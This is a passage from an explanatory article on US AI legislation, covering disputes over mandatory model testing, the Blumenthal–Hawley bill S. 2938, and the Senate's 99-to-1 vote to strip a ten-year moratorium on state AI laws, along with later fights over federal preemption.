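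The administration's conduct suggests that the disagreement is about how much delay is acceptable. Trump rejected a 90-day voluntary review because of China but accepted a 30-day one. A month of compulsory testing would be less disruptive than the export controls his Commerce Department put on Anthropic's models in June.

Trump also claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that his country would do nothing to impede AI. Since August 2023, however, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. The assessments focus on political content and would be a poor model for the United States, but Chinese developers have made rapid progress while complying with them.

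Blumenthal and Hawley have responded by treating control of the technology as part of the competition. Their framework paired licensing with export controls, their bill covers the risk of a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon, and Hawley defended mandatory testing on national security grounds in his Washington Post article. This is a good reply to the view that testing and competition are incompatible, but a less complete one to Cruz, because the senators have not said how long a delay they would accept.

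### State laws and the vote of 99 to 1

*Preemption*, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject, has caused more trouble for AI bills than any other issue. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget package with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have enacted the clause without Democratic votes. To satisfy the Senate's budget rules, Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money.

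Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on small companies. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws, so a ban would leave people with neither. Amodei, one of the opponents, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt".

Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, decided the outcome. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, but abandoned it a day later. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the clause. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

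Hawley was one of the first Republican senators to oppose the moratorium and was ready to offer his own amendment against it. Blumenthal also voted to remove it. Neither wrote the amendment that passed, but they were on the same side as Blackburn, who became a cosponsor of S. 2938 the following March.

The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the clause only after his deal with Blackburn had collapsed and he was certain to lose. He and the White House kept pushing for preemption. After Congress left it out of the annual defence bill too, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot override state laws alone, so Trump still needed the courts or Congress.

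Preemption of state laws then became a condition for passing almost any federal AI bill. Cruz said in September 2026 that national standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Cantwell opposed overriding those laws if the federal standard was too weak. The House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a compromise, overriding state laws on AI development for three years, but Roll Call reported that the override made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

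A deal is possible in principle, because companies want a single set of rules badly enough to accept fairly strict ones. But each side has to give up something certain for something vague. A Californian senator, for example, would trade a state law already in force for federal standards that an agency had not yet written and that a president who disliked them might never enforce.

S. 2938 avoids the dispute by leaving state laws alone. This suits both sponsors and removes one reason for Democrats to oppose the bill, but it offers the companies and Cruz nothing in return for their support. A developer would have to meet both the Energy Department's requirements and California's, and complying with one would not reduce its obligations under the other.
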